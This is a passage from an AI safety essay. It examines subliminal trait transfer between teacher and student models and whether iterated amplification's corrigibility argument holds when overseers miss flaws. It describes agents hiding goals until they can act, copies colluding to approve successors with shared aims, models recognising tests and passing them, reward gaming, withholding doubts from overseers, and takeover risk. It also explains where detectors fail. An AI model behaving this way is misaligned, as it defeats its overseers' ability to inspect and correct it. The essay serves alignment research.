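Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student are the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the two had in common, using small language models. Among students whose preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every control, in Pythia models of the same size, the median increase was 35 percentage points when the teacher and student were the same model. It was 6 points when they shared only their initial weights, and less than 1 point when they differed in both initial weights and the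 order of their training data. Successive agents in iterated amplification would probably have the same base model, particularly if the developer restarted each round from a fixed one. A student built on an unrelated model might inherit less.

The effect can also depend on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one student to prefer wolves. About 50% of its answers mentioned wolves when the test used the same system prompt as the training, compared with 13% when the system prompt was empty. An inspection that used a different prompt could therefore miss a trait that would appear in normal use.

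Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights, because the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues corrected this conclusion. They did confirm a large difference between the two methods. On a set of about 25,800 number sequences, a fully trained student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible add-on did so 87% of the time. But the effect also grew stronger with more training data and with penalties that keep a student close to its starting point. Tang and colleagues saw the effect in a fully trained small model. A developer therefore can't rule it out by avoiding LoRA, and the large amounts of data that distillation uses might make it stronger.

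Complicated traits may be harder to pass on through numbers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method clearly transferred a simple preference in only one of four models and failed to transfer the belief that AI is superior to humans. A preference for owls is also very different from a disposition to hide leaks.

Ordinary text can transmit more serious flaws. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give harmful answers on one topic and kind of task, such as medical advice, then used them to train student models on harmless requests. In one method, students copied the teacher's answers after a filter removed any that seemed misaligned. In another, students wrote their own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability that it would have written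 each word.

The Llama-3.1-8B teachers gave coherent but misaligned answers 83% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the original model. Students that copied filtered answers reached 58%, and students that wrote their own reached 67%. With mathematics problems instead of general requests, the students' rates were 26% and 25%. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, filtering the students' own answers before they learned from them didn't reduce the final rate of misalignment.

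The second method points to a risk when an overseer scores an agent's work instead of supplying answers to copy. The pattern of scores can change the agent's disposition even if every answer it learns from looks fine. However, the teacher in this experiment scored every word, which gave it far more influence than one score for a whole answer would. Nobody has shown that an overseer's occasional scores would have the same effect.

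The students were also less misaligned than their teachers. Based on the higher of the two figures for general requests, they lost about a fifth of the teachers' excess misalignment over the original model's 7%. If every round lost the same share, less than a third of the excess would remain after five rounds. That would fit the fading that Roe and colleagues often saw. But Askin and colleagues tested only one generation of students, and no overseer inspected them.

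Askin and colleagues also tried the reverse, using a teacher without the flaw to train misaligned students. This brought the students almost back to the original model's level, even though the training requests had nothing specifically to do with safety. A developer who had kept an older, sound version of the agent could try to repair a newer one in this way, but would first have to know that the newer one was flawed. Askin and colleagues suggest that recovery may have been easy because their models had received extensive safety training before acquiring the flaw. An agent flawed from the beginning would have no such training to return to.

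## What remains of the argument if some flaws escape

An overseer that inspects agents over many rounds will eventually miss a flaw. Christiano's safety argument allows for this, because its induction only requires the overseer to catch flaws serious enough to put an agent outside the basin of corrigibility. The effect of a miss on the argument therefore depends on whether the flaw was that serious.

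### Four kinds of missed flaw

Suppose A(2) often fails to recognise a password that a program has encoded before writing it to a log, and the overseer misses this weakness. A(2) still tries to tell H about its mistakes. When a customer reports a leak in a module that A(2) approved, A(2) searches its past verdicts for similar code and tells H about 11 other modules that may have the same problem. The induction still holds, because A(2) is as corrigible as before and H can correct the weakness once it comes to light. If the weakness has a 25% chance of being found and corrected in each round, the chance that it lasts ten rounds is less than 6%. Flaws of taste, such as a preference for long-winded reports, matter even less, because H sees them every day. But a weakness at inspection also harms the next overseer, and enough such weaknesses can push the series past the tipping point at which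 flaws keep accumulating.

A(2) may also have a flaw that it can't notice itself, such as approving one vendor's files without realising that it hasn't examined them. It would willingly tell H about the flaw, but it doesn't know the flaw exists. The induction survives in a weakened form. A(2) is still inside the basin, but that doesn't help H find the flaw, which will last until someone thinks to test the vendor's notice. The argument must now also assume that the flaw does no serious harm in the meantime and doesn't turn into something worse as later agents become more capable.

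A flaw in corrigibility damages the process that repairs other flaws. Suppose A(2) has learned that H works faster without interruptions, so it stops mentioning its doubts when a deadline is close. It means no harm and would answer truthfully if H asked. This is still worse than a mistake about what H wants, because an agent that volunteers less gets less correction. In the earlier invented example, correction halves the error each round, training adds at most 3, and the basin extends to an error of 10. An overlooked mistake about H's preferences might raise the error from 6 to 8, after which it drifts back towards 6. But if A(2)'s silence means that 80% of the error carries over each round instead of 50%, and training adds the full 3 each time, the error rises from 6 to 7.8, 9.2 and 10.4, leaving the basin after three rounds. With the full 3 added each round, the error eventually leaves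 the basin if more than 70% carries over.

The induction therefore continues if the loss of corrigibility is slight, though with less room for further errors, and stops if the loss is large. A(3) may still turn out well in that case, but the argument no longer gives any reason to expect it.

Finally, A(2) might want something that H would object to and deliberately hide this until it has a good chance of getting it. This also stops the induction, and H can no longer trust the inspections, because copies of A(2) that help H inspect A(3) have a reason to approve an A(3) that shares their aim and to find fault with one that doesn't. H sees agent after agent pass, just as H would if everything were going well. The ability to hide in this way already exists. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said that AI systems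 can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

### The case for the ravine

Christiano's image of a ravine rather than a balance beam is most convincing as a claim about which kinds of missed flaws are common. Suppose training produces 1,000 flaws across a series of agents, only two of them serious, and the overseer misses 5% of flaws of every kind. If any miss is fatal, as on a balance beam, the series is almost certain to fail, but if only the two serious flaws matter, as in a ravine, the chance of missing at least one of them is just under 10%.

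He expects serious flaws to be rare because, as he argued in his reply about treacherous turns, only a distinct event can take an agent out of the basin. In *Corrigibility*, he described such an event as a "jump to a completely different part of the landscape". The overseer can look mainly for jumps and leave smaller drift to agents that want it corrected.

This defence is a good answer to the objection that a single miss ruins the scheme. Its weak point is the assumption that the overseer misses serious flaws no more often than trivial ones. An agent has far more reason to hide a planned betrayal than clumsy variable names. If the overseer misses half of all serious flaws, the chance that it misses at least one of the two is 75%.

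Small flaws may also become dangerous without growing. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind prover-estimator debate, told 80,000 Hours that he saw no strong argument that a slightly misaligned model would remain harmless as its abilities grew. A model that games its rewards in minor ways might one day realise that it could carry out a terrible long-term plan, and it isn't clear why it would then become good. Irving is far from the most pessimistic researcher in the field. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate in which Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

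### Running out of visible problems

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen challenges the ravine metaphor more directly. Gillen accepts that developers who test for problems and fix them will quickly deal with all the ones they can see, but expects them to run out of evidence before they reach the most important problems, which will appear only when conditions change.

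The argument rests on a comparison with shipbuilding. An engineer has to build a new kind of cargo ship and can test it only on a lake, but the customer wants to know that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks, drag and bad handling under load all show up on the lake and are easy to fix. Working out how the ocean differs from the lake is harder. The engineer has to estimate the greatest stress that waves can cause, test whether each component could bear it, and allow for rust, sea life and mistakes by the crew. Gillen thinks a careful engineer would succeed, but one who only fixed what went wrong on the lake would fail.

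Testing a ship on a lake is like testing an AI that has little control over its situation, has learned little since its training, and hasn't thought about how to improve itself. Sailing the ship through a storm is like using the same AI after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. AI developers mostly have to guess how the two situations are connected, while shipbuilders have theories about it. The developers' easiest fix is to train the AI on examples of the bad behaviour. The behaviour then goes away, but they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the AI to pass the test.

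Gillen uses human psychology to illustrate flaws that could get through. People can have a desire they have never thought about because it has always been out of reach. They can also have habits that they keep because their parents and teachers approve, but would drop after careful thought. Someone who tries to please an imagined mentor may come to know the mentor's blind spots well enough to exploit them.

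In an agent, these would all start as flaws it can't notice and could later become flaws in its corrigibility. An A(2) that sincerely wants to help can't warn H about them, since it can only guess how its successors will think. This casts doubt on the conclusion that a weaker form of the induction survives unnoticed flaws. That conclusion depends on such flaws staying harmless, but each round of iterated amplification produces an agent that can do things its predecessors couldn't, and so has new chances to discover what it wants.

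### What Gillen's critics say

Gillen considers the counterargument that every problem found and fixed improves the odds, especially as developers get better at looking inside models and predicting the effects of training. Gillen agrees, but thinks the benefit levels off once the visible problems are gone. Developers then have to estimate how much risk is left before they decide whether to go on. Gillen estimates this by imagining the inside of an intelligent system in detail and listing the changes that no test would reveal but that would matter later. After doing this for several ideas of how such a system might work, Gillen concluded that the iterative path was almost guaranteed to fail. Gillen admits the exercise could exaggerate the risk by encouraging far-fetched ideas, or understate it because nobody thinks of everything.

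Another counterargument, close to Christiano's scheme, is that developers could expose the AI to the new conditions gradually, continually searching for situations that make it misbehave and training it on them. Gillen replies that by then the AI would be a superhuman researcher. If it discovered that it would rather not accept correction, it might well leave no evidence of this, because an agent that recognises a test of corrigibility can easily pass it.

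Gillen doesn't expect an AI's written reasoning to solve the problem either. An AI won't write about a desire it hasn't discovered yet, and a capable one may consider the consequences before it writes a thought down. Gillen expects developers to see a few ambiguous signs of trouble, retrain the AI until the signs disappear, and then trust it with more.

A commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle ground, in which the AI notices a problem as it emerges and reports it while it still wants to. Gillen replied that many of these changes are sudden, as when a person realises that a habit is working against them and immediately stops endorsing it. Another commenter pointed out that people often keep a habit for years after that, and that people usually lose their religious faith in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison with losing faith, in which developers are like a pastor who tries to catch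 doubts early, and agreed that this approach can sometimes work.

An overseer is much more likely to notice an agent losing its corrigibility if the loss is gradual. Suppose the overseer inspects the agent once per round, and each inspection has a 40% chance of detecting the loss. If the loss takes one round, the overseer will probably miss it. If it takes five rounds and the inspections are independent, the overseer has a 92% chance of noticing in time.

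Other commenters questioned the comparison with ships, suggesting that the lake may be a lot like the ocean, so a ship built to twice the necessary strength would be safe. One proposed leaving bolts in warm seawater, where they would rust much faster, and then testing whether they could withstand a freak wave. The equivalent for A(2) would be to create later conditions early, for example by letting it reflect at length on its own aims in a sealed environment. Christiano made a related argument in 2022, that developers could study reward hacking in controlled settings and choose safety methods that had no particular reason to fail just when failure became catastrophic. This seems to be the best answer to Gillen, although it works less well for an agent that might recognise the test.

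The scenario *AI 2027* describes a chain of overseers much like the one in iterated amplification. Developers start with an AI whose written reasoning they can read, and try different ways of training it until its goals look right. That AI oversees the training of a smarter one whose reasoning people can't read, which in turn oversees the next. In one exchange about this scenario, Gillen replied that the developers would only have found a way to train an AI whose reasoning looked corrigible, and that an AI can look corrigible in many ways without being so. The rest of the chain would then depend on an agent that nobody had good reason to trust.

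The claim that failure is nearly certain seems too strong, because it comes from imagining designs and not from measuring anything. But it is hard to avoid the weaker conclusion that good behavior from A(1), A(2) and A(3) while they have few opportunities to do harm provides little evidence about an A(10) that has many.

### Two ways of measuring closeness

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, once made much the same claim as Christiano. In 2024, Harms proposed training AI for corrigibility alone and argued that nearly corrigible systems would help their developers make them more corrigible. In 2025, after discussions with Gillen and others, Harms wrote that this picture obscures a serious difficulty because it confuses nearly corrigible behavior with a nearly corrigible mind. An agent can have the first while being far from the second.

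Harms imagines that no neural network can be perfectly corrigible, although some come close. Developers might then get most of the way to perfect corrigibility through small corrections, but going the rest of the way would require a different kind of mind. In this scenario, small changes to a mind can also greatly change how corrigible it is, so retraining A(2) to remove a minor flaw might push it out of the basin. The correction step of the induction would then be a source of risk.

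Harms also came to agree that developers would probably run out of visible flaws long before they had a robustly corrigible agent. Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, because developers might recover from a near miss, but thinks it would be wiser not to build such an agent until people understand alignment better. Harms withdrew a mathematical definition of the target because an agent that maximised it would have had a reason to ruin the universe. No researcher who had read the earlier work seems to have noticed the error.

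### The overseer's own values

Everything so far assumes that H is a sound standard for the agent to follow. Dai (2022) questions this in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* H's current preferences may be a distorted version of what H would want after more thought. H might give too much weight to a fashionable ideology, or prefer advisers who never disagree. H might also make innocent mistakes in new situations, such as when powerful AI makes new experiences or changes to the mind possible and H has to judge which are safe.

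The detector can't catch mistakes that the overseer wouldn't want to correct, because they don't count as flaws. For example, if H likes reassurance and wouldn't want to change that, an agent that gives reassuring reports has no flaw. The overseer could be correct to pass every agent, and the induction could hold in every round, but the final agent would still serve H's mistakes.

Dai concludes that corrigibility leads to a good outcome only if H's values also have a basin of attraction, so that H and the agent together drift towards better ones. But if human values have a broad basin, an AI that learned them only roughly might also end up with good values. Corrigibility would then lose much of its advantage over approaches that teach an AI human values directly.

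One commenter suggested that the basin might be wide in some directions and narrow in others, so that people would be safe if they were careful enough. Dai doubted that people would be careful enough, given how few researchers were studying how people should improve their own values. Another commenter defended Christiano, arguing that corrigibility aims to keep mistakes reversible, whereas an AI that learns values directly may make its best guess permanent. Dai answered that an overseer who doesn't want to hear criticism could also make mistakes permanent, and that developers could at least examine what a value-learning AI had learned. Neither side offered evidence about how wide the basin around human values is, so its width remains an assumption that even a perfect flaw detector would not test.

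### Keeping approval without amplification

Steven Byrnes rejects the training scheme but keeps the kind of agent Christiano wanted it to produce. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, he argues that an agent that tries to maximise the approval it will receive has a reason to deceive or even brainwash its supervisor. If the agent instead judges each plan by whether the supervisor would approve of it now, it rejects those plans, because the supervisor doesn't want to be deceived or brainwashed.

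Byrnes thinks people sometimes work in the second way. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, but Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan and so dislikes it too. Byrnes concludes that such a motive can exist in a mind with powerful general intelligence, and that researchers might be able to build something like it into an AI.

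Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to get from there to a safe AI. When a commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good, Byrnes replied that the post wasn't a plan. Gillen's example of the person who learns to get around an imagined mentor shows how this reliance on imagined approval can fail. Abandoning iterated amplification therefore doesn't remove the need for a detector, since someone still has to notice when the H in the agent's mind no longer resembles the real one.

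### What the fallbacks cost

If the overseer can't catch every serious flaw, developers could take smaller steps, though this would require more rounds. To have a 95% chance of getting through nine rounds without missing a serious flaw, they can accept a risk of at most 0.57% per round. With ninety rounds, the limit is 0.057%. Making each step a tenth as large therefore reduces the overall risk only if it makes a serious miss more than ten times less likely in each round. That is plausible if corrigibility is lost gradually, but much less plausible if an agent is already hiding its aims, because more rounds give it more inspections to practise on and more successors to influence.

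Developers could also add a second detector with different blind spots, such as a tool that reads the agent's internal activity or an inspector built from an unrelated model. Suppose the overseer misses 10% of serious flaws and the second detector misses 20%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 2%. But if the second detector misses 60% of the flaws that get past the overseer, together they miss 6%. Developers can measure that 60% only on planted flaws. A second detector also adds false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of sound agents, independently of the other, the pair will flag nearly 10% of them.

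The larger drawback is that developers can't use the second detector to improve the agent, because Christiano's warning about training away whatever transparency tools reveal applies here too. To keep the detector useful, they have to leave it out of training and treat an alarm as a reason to stop or go back to an earlier agent. Every alarm, even a false one, then sets development back, which creates pressure to explain alarms away.

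The developers could instead stop at the last round in which they verified that detection works. Suppose H and copies of A(1) find nearly all the flaws that testers planted in versions of A(2), but H and copies of A(2) miss many of those planted in A(3). The developers then discard A(3) and keep A(2). H can still review the 400,000-line program by giving one module to each of 20 copies of A(2) and combining their reports. This is slower than using A(3), and H still can't complete tasks that need many more rounds.

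Verification is also limited because developers have to test in safe situations, and their results may not carry over to dangerous ones. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could actually succeed in going rogue. Stopping early helps because a less capable agent will encounter fewer of them.

Gillen thinks the iterative approach could lead to only one good future, in which development stops. Engineers, or the AI agents working with them, would realise that they weren't good enough at finding and fixing problems. They would then push for a pause and for research into systems whose beliefs and desires people can read. But if only one developer stopped, the others could continue.

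### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano himself now wants AI companies to stop part of their work. In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto. He told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

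In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his opinion of the companies' work on better algorithms: "they should stop that right now".

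These estimates concern companies that are racing to build much more capable systems with other methods, so they don't measure how well iterated amplification would work. They also reflect poor security and weak governance as well as unsolved technical problems. Patel also reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that Christiano hopes AI systems will find a solution as they improve. People would then face the detection problem again, because they would have to recognise whether a solution proposed by an AI was sound.

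The interview is most relevant to the option of stopping. Christiano expects slowing down to be costly and painful once AI systems are improving very rapidly. If a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance someone would leak or steal the system or the methods behind it. He therefore wants companies to pause work on algorithms until they can protect both the system and the methods. A developer who planned to stop at the last verified round would need that protection in place before reaching it.
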